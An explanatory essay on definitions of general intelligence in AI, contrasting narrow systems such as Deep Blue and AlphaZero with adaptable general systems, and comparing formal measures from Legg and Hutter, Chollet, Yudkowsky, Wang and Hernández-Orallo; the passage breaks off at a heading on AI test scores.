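# General intelligence as adaptability, and how it differs from superhuman skill at single tasks

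## Specialised systems that beat people, and what they cannot do

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish specialised systems, which do one kind of thing, from general ones, which can do, or learn to do, many different things. The usual example of a specialised system is Deep Blue, a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s. In May 1997, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match, after losing to him 4 to 2 in 1996. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the machine, no computer had previously beaten a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament time controls.

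Deep Blue chose its moves by searching a branching tree of its possible moves, the replies to each, and the moves that could follow. It scored the positions at the ends of the branches and worked back from those scores to the most promising move. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, explained in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that a general-purpose supercomputer did part of the search and passed the more complex parts to custom chess chips, which returned their values. Together they searched 100 million to 200 million positions a second, usually looking six to eight pairs of moves ahead and in some lines twenty or more. The American Physical Society put Kasparov's rate at about three positions a second.

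Deep Blue relied very little on machine learning. Campbell recalled that learning methods for games were still too primitive to help much, so the team put the chess knowledge in by hand. Grandmasters, especially Joel Benjamin, helped choose the opening moves and played practice games to find the machine's weaknesses. The programmers then tried to fix each weakness, but they could not always do so because they had built some of the instructions directly into the chips. Deep Blue's strength therefore came from knowledge and hardware specific to chess. In an interview for AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022), Campbell said that "Deep Blue only plays chess" and that the team would have had to build a new system after even a small change to the rules.

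Deep Blue could not play checkers, which is a simpler game than chess. A different program, Chinook, held the checkers title. *Mastering Games with AI* (Allen, 2018) describes Chinook as a combination of tree search, a hand-tuned formula for judging positions, a prepared set of openings and a database of endgames with eight pieces or fewer. Deep Blue used a similar combination. The approach worked for both games because people adapted it to each one, but neither program could have played the other's game.

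Deep Blue could find a winning chess move but could not drive to the store and buy milk. This example comes from *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the reverse example in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. A self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move, even with a chessboard in plain view of its camera.

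A machine can master chess without general abilities. Many people in the 1970s assumed otherwise, because they thought that chess called on the whole of human reasoning. François Chollet, an AI researcher, discusses this mistake in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He grants that people use general abilities to learn chess, but sees no clear path from skill at chess to general ability. He adds that what the builders of chess programs had learned carried over only to similar board games.

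### One method, three players

Programs took longer to beat the best people at Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that nobody found good rules of thumb to write into a program, so the knowledge had to come from machine learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned at first from databases of human games. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, and its co-creator Hassabis (2026) describes it in *From games to biology and beyond* as the first program to defeat a world champion at Go. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, without human games. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

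*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero works. The system is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of how the game will end, where −1 is a loss and +1 a win. A search then uses the probabilities to decide which moves to examine more closely and the estimates to judge the positions they lead to.

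At the start the parameters are random, and so is the play. The program plays itself over and over, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p*, where *z* is the actual result of the game and *π* is the share of the search that went to each move. (A further small term keeps the parameters from growing too large.) The first part moves the network's estimate *v* towards the actual result. The second moves its initial move probabilities *p* towards those produced by looking ahead. Better initial probabilities improve the search, which then gives the network better targets to learn from.

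None of this is specific to chess. The system's only game knowledge is the basic rules, and Silver and colleagues used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from the amount of random noise that makes the program try unusual moves. *AlphaZero*, a later paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), gives the training time as about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The trained chess program then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion program built by hand like Deep Blue, and won 155 and lost six. It examined about 60 thousand positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million.

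*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that one can be "general *and* strong". The description fits if "AlphaZero" means the training method, which was general at least across board games, and a later extension of it also learned Atari video games. The trained players were not general, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the three games, and the one that beat Stockfish could not play Go.

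In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) tested nine small changes to the rules of chess, such as banning castling or limiting pawns to one square per move. For each variant they trained a new AlphaZero from scratch, for a million training steps. They retrained it because they wanted near-optimal play, which does not prove that the AlphaZero trained on ordinary chess would have been helpless without castling. It might well have managed a decent game. But when the grandmasters Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played a no-castling match in London in December 2019, they did not have to learn chess again from random moves. DeepMind's researchers wrote in 2018 that systems that master a skill to a very high standard often fail on "even slightly modified tasks".

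### The terms

Here, a *task* is a problem with a defined goal and a way to tell success from failure, such as winning a game of chess from the starting position. A *domain* is a family of tasks that share rules or structure, such as chess, which includes full games, endgame puzzles and five-minute games.

A *specialised* or *narrow* system, such as Deep Blue, works only in the single domain it was built or trained for. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", gives a practical sign of narrowness in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). He writes that people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system after even a small change in context to restore its performance. A *general* system performs, or can learn to perform, across many unlike domains, as a person does. Generality comes in degrees, and the method behind AlphaZero has more of it than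 Deep Blue but far less than a child.

*Breadth* is the range of tasks a system can do competently, and *level* is how well it does a given task. A schoolteacher who drives, cooks, keeps accounts and plays poor chess has far more breadth than Deep Blue but a lower level at chess. A level is *superhuman* when it is higher than that of the best unaided people.

*Adaptability* is how quickly a system becomes competent at an unfamiliar task, and how little experience of that task it needs. The If Anyone Builds It page illustrates this with two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can work out how to reach an address neither has visited, while Alice will struggle. The page advises asking how much a system learns rather than how much it knows.

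Adaptability is easy to confuse with breadth, since a system that learns new things readily will usually end up able to do many. But makers can also give a system breadth by training it on one thing after another, and it may then be no better than Alice when something new comes along. Learning speed can also mislead. AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours, which is fast by the clock but very slow by the amount of experience it needed. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind repurposed its AlphaGo AI* reports that the program played 44 million games against itself in that time, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

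### Training and running

AlphaZero could play so many games in nine hours because it used a large amount of *computation*, the number of elementary operations (such as additions and multiplications) that a system performs. Deep Blue, for example, carried out 11.38 billion arithmetic operations a second, by IBM's figures.

A system can use computation during *training*, when a procedure adjusts its parameters, and during *running*, when the parameters stay fixed and the system does its job. To train AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games and another 64 to adjust the networks, whereas the finished player ran on one machine with four such chips. Deep Blue used nearly all its computation to search during the game. It had hardly any training in this sense, because the work of its programmers and grandmasters took the place of training.

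More computation can help during both training and play. A longer training run can produce a better network, and a trained player given more time per move can search further and play better. However, the extra search does not change the player's parameters, so it does not improve from one game to the next.

Training on a single game produces a system that plays that game, but training on text turned out to produce much broader abilities. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue a passage of text. OpenAI trained one such model, GPT-3, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Text on that scale contains translations next to their originals, questions followed by answers, and sums followed by their results. A network that gets better at continuing such passages also gets better at translating, answering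 questions and adding, though nobody has set it these tasks separately.

A user gives GPT-3 a task by writing it as text. If a prompt lists a few English words, each with its French equivalent, and ends with a new English word, the most likely continuation is the French for that word. OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They gave it an instruction alone, an instruction with one worked example, or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stayed the same, so any improvement from the examples happened while it was running. Larger models improved more with examples, but even the largest did poorly on some tasks.

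Here a single network handles all the tasks, whereas AlphaZero's method produced a separate network for each of its three games. In 2022 Campbell told IoT World Today, for *Knowledge gaps, inaccuracies remain a weak spot for AI*, that most AI was still about as narrow as in 1997 but that systems based on language models had begun to do more than one thing. Since then such systems have moved to the centre of the field under the name "general-purpose AI". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for systems that can perform a variety of tasks, including producing text, images, video and audio and operating a computer.

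These systems are not necessarily adaptable. A model that handles an unfamiliar prompt may be working out something new or drawing on something similar in its enormous training text, and the two can look alike from the outside. According to the same report, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, which is further training after the main run, and from extra computation at the time of use. Post-training often includes practice on particular kinds of problem, such as programming, so the description of a model doing tasks it was not specifically trained for fits GPT-3 better than its successors.

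### The question

This history raises two questions. The first is whether general intelligence means adaptability. Deep Blue makes it hard to believe that great skill at one task is enough, but general intelligence might require only a wide range of skills, however a system acquired them, or it might require the ability to learn new ones.

If general intelligence is adaptability, what would follow from combining adaptability like a person's with far more computation than a brain has? The question arises because engineers can add computation to a machine, as DeepMind did with its 5,000 chips, but not to a brain. People who expect a great deal to follow often speak of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest.

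Machines already beat the best people at the tasks in which they specialise. People still have a wider range of abilities, because they can learn to do things that neither evolution nor anyone else prepared them for. A single system could have both strengths, and it would then be as far ahead of people in nearly everything as Deep Blue's successors are in chess.

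## Intelligence defined as the ability to adapt

A young child learns quickly but can do far less than an adult. Whether the child is less intelligent depends on whether intelligence means what someone can do or how readily they learn. Among psychologists, Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", while V. A. C. Henmon also counted the knowledge a person already has.

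The AI researchers Legg and Hutter include both definitions in a survey in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and see the disagreement as one about time. Someone who can solve a hard problem immediately may have met it before, while someone who solves it only in the very long run may have tried every possibility, which takes little intelligence. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

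### Performance across environments

Legg and Hutter then defined this idea mathematically. Informally, they define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an environment can be any game, puzzle or situation.

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, two 50-cent coins are tossed repeatedly, and a player guesses each time whether zero, one or two heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they strongly favour heads, guessing two is better, but the player can learn this only by watching the tosses.

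The "universal intelligence" Υ of an agent *π* is its expected reward in every environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all *μ* in *E*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any such history.
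- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each additional bit of complexity.

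There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones to reward agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they have seen. Intelligence tests also reward this preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and continues with 58.

Deep Blue gets a very low score. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess is just one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. The learner takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It would play chess very badly, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit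 simple patterns in many environments.

The formula has no separate term for learning, but an agent must learn in order to score well. The same agent *π* faces every environment in the sum without being told which one it is in. It has to work this out from the observations and rewards, and the longer it takes, the more reward it may miss. Defining intelligence by performance therefore partly defines it by adaptability too.

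Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes that the weights make the simplest problems count far more than others. An environment whose shortest description is 100 bits longer than another's counts about 10^30 times less, so most work that people regard as demanding would hardly affect the score. The weights also depend somewhat on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they acknowledge that nobody has found an elegant way to remove the dependence.

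### Skill and the cost of learning it

Chollet puts learning at the centre of his definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In simplified form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

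*Skill* is the level the system reaches. *Priors* are the part of the solution it had from the start, from its programmers or from evolution. *Experience* is the relevant information it takes in while learning the task. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that goes beyond what the practice examples require, and it is zero if the test only repeats the practice. The full formula also averages over the courses of training a system might receive and gives more weight to more valuable tasks. Chollet measures the quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter do, so nobody can calculate them exactly either.

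Suppose two systems both reach full skill, 1, on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, so they would tie on a test of skill alone. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs 0.4 units of experience and the other needs 4.9. The first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 for intelligence, and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 4.9) = 0.1.

Chollet divides by priors and experience because developers can raise a system's skill by adding more of either. Deep Blue's team relied mainly on priors, in this case hand-coded chess knowledge. DeepMind used experience instead, training AlphaZero on 44 million practice games. Skill gained in either way doesn't show how well the system would cope with a different task.

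More recently, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also focused on learning in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, but they would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. They propose that AI research aim for a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They argue that definitions based on learning are more practical than those based on performance, because researchers can time how long a system takes to master something new, while performance definitions require an ever-growing list of tests.

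However, adaptation speed can be measured by elapsed time or by the amount of experience needed, and AlphaZero was fast only in elapsed time. Goldfeder and colleagues write of minimising "adaptation time", which suggests elapsed time, and a developer can often shorten that by adding computers. More computers do not by themselves reduce the number of games a system needs. Chollet's formula, which accounts for experience, therefore rates AlphaZero lower than a measure of elapsed time would.

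Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise Legg and Hutter for emphasising ability over adaptability. They are right that the formula adds up ability, but they overlook that the agent starts each environment without knowing which one it is in. Legg and Hutter state that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from past data.

### Efficiency and Hanson's objection

Neither Legg and Hutter's formula nor Chollet's penalizes computation. An agent that thinks for a trillion steps before each move scores the same as one that makes identical moves after ten steps. Yudkowsky disagreed with leaving out computation and defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

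Optimising here means bringing about outcomes that rank high in one's preferences. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky (2008) measures this by how rare such outcomes are among all possible outcomes. If only one possible outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one achieved, the optimisation measures 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. "Cross-domain" means that the system must do this in many different domains, which rules out Deep Blue. "Efficient" means that it should not use excessive resources, and Yudkowsky had suggested dividing the optimisation by the resources used.

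A reader named Toby tested the measure with the puzzle of writing ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two sequences qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce one. Many more sequences would make a pleasant song when played as a sound file, so a song scores fewer bits, although it seems much harder to write. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the pattern at once, and that it would be harder for someone guessing at random. This reply is consistent, but it means that rarity alone does not capture what people find impressive about a solution.

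The economist Robin Hanson objected that "dividing by the resources used" makes little sense and that Yudkowsky needed a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs. For example, one chess program might play decently on a phone and no better on a supercomputer, while another plays badly on a phone and superbly on a supercomputer. A ratio of output to computation would probably favour the first on both machines, whereas a production function would show how each program's play changes with the hardware.

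Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources was "very naive". If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second may be much better designed. He also saw problems with Hanson's alternative. Economists can add up unlike inputs because markets price them, but working out what the inputs are worth itself takes intelligence. Many mental inputs and outputs are also unique. An essay might draw on a thousand memories, and it is unclear how much of a resource they amount to. Yudkowsky was willing to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs cannot be ranked.

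Hanson was right to object to the ratio, and the partial ordering keeps most of what Yudkowsky wanted from it. In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, still offered "optimization power divided by resources used" as its working definition of intelligence in *What is Intelligence?*, while admitting that it was imprecise. Hanson's alternative is more useful for working out what an adaptable system would gain from far more computation than a brain has, because that gain depends on how output grows with input.

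The AI researcher Pei Wang went further than Yudkowsky by making scarcity part of the definition. In 1995, he defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources", a formulation that Legg and Hutter quote. A machine that already knew everything relevant and had unlimited time would not need to adapt, so its success would not be intelligence in Wang's sense.

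Legg and Hutter consider it either superfluous or wrong to include limited resources in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if every real agent has limited resources, the definition need not mention them, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human learning and problem-solving abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because it had a smaller brain. This is a stronger objection to measuring intelligence relative to brain size than to Wang's definition, which requires only that an agent cope with limited resources, as both the rat and the person do.

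The definitions differ most in what they count as a cost:

| Definition | What it measures | Cost of experience | Cost of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Only the reward lost while learning | None |
| Chollet | Skill beyond what practice and priors supply | Counted directly | None |
| Yudkowsky | Rare, preferred outcomes in many domains | Counted as a resource | Counted as a resource |
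| Wang | Adaptation despite scarcity | Scarcity is a condition | Scarcity is a condition |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Speed of acquiring new skills | Only the time it takes | Only the time it takes |

The last column matters when engineers give a machine more computation. If the machine then learns more from the same experience, it becomes more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition and by Chollet's. But it might become less intelligent by Yudkowsky's original ratio, even though it could do more. The two formulas that leave out computation therefore better measure what a machine could achieve, while Yudkowsky's ratio comes closer to measuring how well someone designed it.

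### Where a system's breadth comes from

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo made a related distinction between two ways of building a system that can do many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise the system for each task separately. In the generalisation-based approach, the system can do new tasks with little or no training on them because it uses what it learned from other tasks. Ngo compares the first approach to electricity, which is useful for almost everything but needs a specially designed device for each use. GPT-3, which learned only to continue text, is closer to the second approach.

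Ngo's distinction is about how a system acquired its abilities, not how many it has. Two systems might pass the same hundred tests, one because its developers trained it on all hundred and the other because it worked out most of them for itself. There would be more reason to expect the second system to pass a new kind of test.

### Four hard cases

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation by finding each reply in an enormous lookup table. Such a machine could not exist in practice, because a table covering every sequence of just 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would need 10^80 entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Legg and Hutter accept that the machine would be intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments, and they "do not care" how it does so.

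Their position is less strange than it sounds, because the table would need an entry for every possible history to score well across unknown environments. In the coin game, one entry would hold the best guess after a long run of heads and another the best guess after a run of tails. The machine would then change its guesses exactly as a learner would, though nothing inside it had learned. A smaller table with one fixed answer per question could not change its guesses this way and would fail at the first question its makers had left out.

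Both tables score low on Chollet's formula because their priors contain the whole solution, which whoever filled in the answers had to work out. They also score low on Yudkowsky's because of the resources they use. If a table covered everything, who did the thinking would matter only to someone who wanted to know how the table worked. But any table people could build would have gaps, so it would also matter a great deal to the user.

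Natural selection has produced results as varied as wings, eyes and immune systems, and it adapts species to new conditions. But it learns almost entirely by trial and error. Yudkowsky argues that human engineers with the same 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would produce things far superior to biology, and he insists on counting resources partly so that evolution does not rank as intelligent as people. Chollet's formula gives a similar result because evolution needs so much experience, and so does measuring how long it takes. A system that needs millions of generations to adapt is not very intelligent, so a useful definition has to include how fast a system adapts or how much experience it needs.

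Legg and Hutter compare two agents in the same environment. The first quickly learns to earn 0.9 per turn but never improves on that. The second explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns, the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up after 640 turns, when both have 576, and leads from then on.

Which agent is better depends on how much one values early rewards. AI researchers often shrink future rewards by a fixed percentage per turn, but then somebody has to choose the percentage. Legg and Hutter avoid this choice by limiting the total reward in each environment to 1, so the environment determines how much reward is available early and how much late. The quick learner scores higher in some environments and the slow one in others.

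A measure of learning speed also needs a target level of skill. The first agent reaches 0.9 much faster, but it never reaches 1.0. Chollet fixes the level of skill in advance and measures what an agent needs to reach it. Goldfeder and colleagues set their target above the best human level, so an agent that learned quickly but stopped improving below that target would not meet it. A curve showing the level reached after each amount of experience therefore describes adaptability better than a single number does.

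Suppose Alice has memorised a few routes through a town, while Beth has a map. Alice may well get to the hardware store faster, because Beth has to spend more time planning, as *If Anyone Builds It* notes. But Beth wins easily if the test covers the whole town. A town with 100 destinations has 4,950 pairs of places to drive between, and Alice knows perhaps three of the routes. Beth would also do better at avoiding rush-hour traffic, or even at designing the streets of another town.

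A test of results can therefore tell the drivers apart, as long as it includes trips that neither has made before. But it does not show that Beth learns faster, because some of her advantage comes from already knowing this town. To compare how well the two women adapt, one would have to move both to another town and see how soon each could find her way around.

### The case for judging by results

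Many researchers would rather judge systems only by what they can do. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a definition of artificial general intelligence should concern a system's capabilities and not the processes that produce them. MIRI gives the practical reason that people mostly want to know whether an AI will perform well enough to replace human workers, or to improve its own abilities without help, and not whether it has some particular internal feature. Judging by results also allows comparisons between very different things, such as an insect, a person and a computer. A system that does expert work across many occupations will change the economy, however it acquired its skills.

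The main reply is that a test can include only some tasks, and somebody has to choose them. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the party claiming success often chooses them, and can make a system look more general than it is by picking favourable ones. Legg and Hutter raise a similar problem with giving machines human intelligence tests. These tests assume that the test-taker is not just a collection of programs for answering common test questions, which is safe to assume about people but not about computers. A machine built that way might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless for anything else.

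Legg and Hutter suggest dynamic tests as a remedy that keeps the focus on results. Most intelligence tests are static, meaning they check what someone knows and can solve in one sitting. A dynamic test sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each attempt, so the score depends on how much the person improves. Psychologists rarely use such tests, partly because they take so much of the examiner's time, but a computer can give them to a machine.

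Morris and colleagues could accept this remedy, because they count the ability to learn new tasks among the capabilities a general system needs, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Good results are evidence of adaptability if the tests include enough unfamiliar tasks. Results on familiar tasks alone show what a system can do now, which may be all that an employer with a fixed list of jobs needs to know, but they are a poor basis for predicting how it will handle work that nobody prepared it for. General intelligence, in the sense that sets people apart from Deep Blue, is the ability to handle such work. Adaptability is therefore the better definition, as long as the definition also states the level a system has to reach.

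### Two criticisms from 2026

Chollet put his definition into practice by building ARC-AGI, a series of tests made up of unfamiliar abstract puzzles that people find easy. Aguilera Briones reports the criticism that this approach is so closely tied to one class of puzzle that it may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. Its defenders answer that the puzzles are deliberately diverse, and that a system that fails at things most people find easy must have a real gap in its abilities. Aguilera Briones finds this answer reasonable but regards the test's strictness as a choice rather than a neutral description of intelligence.

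The criticism applies more to the tests than to the definition, which covers whatever range of tasks one specifies. It still matters, because nobody can calculate Chollet's formula and researchers use the puzzles instead. Developers can train systems on similar puzzles, and a high score would then reflect experience that the test was supposed to exclude. A low score is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the system cannot handle at least one kind of simple novelty. Researchers could reduce the problem by measuring how fast systems learn in several unrelated domains, such as new games, invented languages and unfamiliar software.

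The second criticism is that a system can be general without being adaptive, or the reverse. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) gives an example of each. A very large model with fixed parameters might perform many roles when people prompt it, which would make it general but not adaptive. A program that solves only one class of equations might still be adaptive, if it adjusts its own methods to each new equation. In the extreme case, a model could learn every task in some range during training and then change nothing about itself when given one of them. Kriuk would call such a system "pretrained", not adaptive.

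Kriuk's idea of adaptability differs from Chollet's in that it depends on who makes the adjustments. Kriuk proposes to measure it by counting the settings that a person has to choose for each task. By this standard, prompting often counts against a model, because a person has to find the right prompt. This seems too strict when the prompt only explains the task. A new employee also needs to be told what the job is, and nobody thinks the employee less adaptable for that. Counting the prompt against the model is more reasonable when someone has to try dozens of wordings before one works, since that person is then doing part of the adapting.

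The equation solver shows that the range of a system's adaptability must be stated. A system that adapts very well within one narrow field is still specialised, and general intelligence would require adaptability across many unlike domains. The fixed model is a harder example because it could match an adaptable system on every test within the range of its training. The two would differ only on tasks outside that range, such as writing programs in a language invented after the training ended.

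## Breadth and level measured separately

When people call one system more intelligent than another, they may mean that it has more breadth or performs at a higher level. An average over many tasks hides this difference, because a system can get the same average by doing a few tasks extremely well or many tasks poorly.

In 2021, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two in the journal Scientific Reports. They give every problem a difficulty *h* and plot the share of problems that a system solves at each difficulty, *ψ*(*h*). Three quantities then describe the curve:

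- *Capability*, Ψ, is the area under the curve.
- *Spread*, *S*, is √((2*H* − Ψ) · Ψ), where *H* is the expected difficulty of the problems the system solves.
- *Generality* is 1 ÷ *S*.

The formula for spread compares the system with one that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. If that cutoff is 6, the area Ψ is 6 and the average difficulty *H* of the solved problems is 3, so 2*H* − Ψ and the spread are both zero. A system with the same area that misses some easy problems must solve some harder ones instead, which raises *H* and therefore the spread.

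Suppose a test has problems from four domains, with difficulties from 0 to 10. A specialist solves every problem in one domain and none in the others, so it solves 25% of the problems at every difficulty. Its capability is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. The problems it solves have an average difficulty of 5, and its spread is √((10 − 2.5) × 2.5), or about 4.33. A beginner who solves everything in all four domains up to difficulty 2.5, and nothing harder, has the same capability but a spread of 0.

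| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves one domain in four at every difficulty | 2.5 | 4.33 | 0.23 |
| Solves everything up to 2.5, nothing beyond | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves only the problems above 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.12 | 0.16 |
| Solves 80% at every difficulty | 8 | 4 | 0.25 |

The system that solves 80% at every difficulty is strong but not fully general, because it fails a fifth of even the easiest problems. The scores aren't enough to tell whether it fails at nearly everything in some domains or makes occasional mistakes in all of them. A user can avoid domains where the system nearly always fails, but has to check for occasional mistakes everywhere. The advantage of the measure is that nobody has to draw boundaries between domains in advance.

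To compare tests with different ranges of difficulty, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to 1. An agent that solves every problem up to some difficulty and none above it scores 1, one that succeeds equally often at every difficulty scores 0, and one that solves only the hardest problems scores −1.

### People, rats and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes of varying difficulty to 496 people. Rescaled generality averaged only 0.31, and about 13% of the people scored below zero, which means they failed more on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

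In another test, 48 people and 12 programs had to complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions in the alphabet did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series that fitted their pattern but missed easy ones that didn't. In a test of recognising distorted pictures, people were both more general and more capable than macaques and six neural networks from the 2010s, but the pictures covered a narrow range of difficulty, which may have made the two measures more similar.

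The pattern has exceptions, since machines were more general than people on one set of simple learning problems. The results also predate today's language models. The researchers described the language models of 2021 as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks, which in their terms would be high generality with low capability.

All of this depends on how one measures difficulty. In one experiment, ten rats had to tell a new smell from ones they had already met, and the measure of difficulty was the number of smells to remember, up to 72. Most of the rats did about equally well at every number, so they scored low on generality. If their memory had filled up, they would have succeeded up to some number and failed beyond it. Perhaps the number of smells was a poor guide to what rats find hard.

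A test of 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species shows the problem more clearly. One scale rated each flower's difficulty by how many of the ten flowers most like it belonged to a different species. By that scale, a neural network was the most capable program and a kind of decision tree was the most general. A second scale, applied to the same flowers and the same answers, rated difficulty by how many steps a decision tree needed to classify each flower. By that scale, two other programs were the most capable and the most general.

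Changing the difficulty scale can change how two systems' capabilities compare, even if the problems stay in the same order. If one system solves everything up to difficulty 4 and another everything up to 8, the second has twice the capability. Squaring each difficulty moves the cutoffs to 16 and 64, which gives the second system four times the capability. Both are still perfectly general. Whether one system is "twice as capable" as another therefore depends on the scale as well as the systems.

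Comparing systems across all tasks would require a difficulty scale that can rank a chess problem against making an omelette. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer scales based on the resources a problem requires, such as memory or computation. A scale based on what most people find easy would favour people, because machines would be rated less general each time they failed at something that comes naturally to us.

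### The g factor

Psychologists already had a number for general intelligence, but it measures something different. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain this.

To estimate *g*, researchers give many people the same tests and find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variance (a measure of how much people's scores differ). If every pair of *k* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, this sum accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k* of the total variance, which is 55% for ten tests with a correlation of 0.5. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people.

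This percentage describes a population. A *g* factor is found from differences between people, so one person's results cannot show one. A person can still be scored on *g*, but the score does not show how evenly their abilities are distributed, and a population with a strong *g* factor can still include a few extreme specialists. In the maze test, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some of the people were very general. *g* also does not reflect abilities that everybody shares. For example, nearly all people can learn a language, which makes them much more general but explains little about why some score higher than others.

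The factor is also only as general as the tests. A hundred chess programs of very different strengths would probably show an extremely strong common factor across endgames, puzzles and five-minute games, even though they could only play chess.

Krakauer distinguishes the well-established statistical regularity called *g* from the disputed claim that a single capacity causes it. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that test scores would also correlate if each test drew on many small abilities, some of them shared with other tests. For example, arithmetic and map reading might both need attention and working memory without relying on a single capacity called intelligence.

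### One factor in AI test scores

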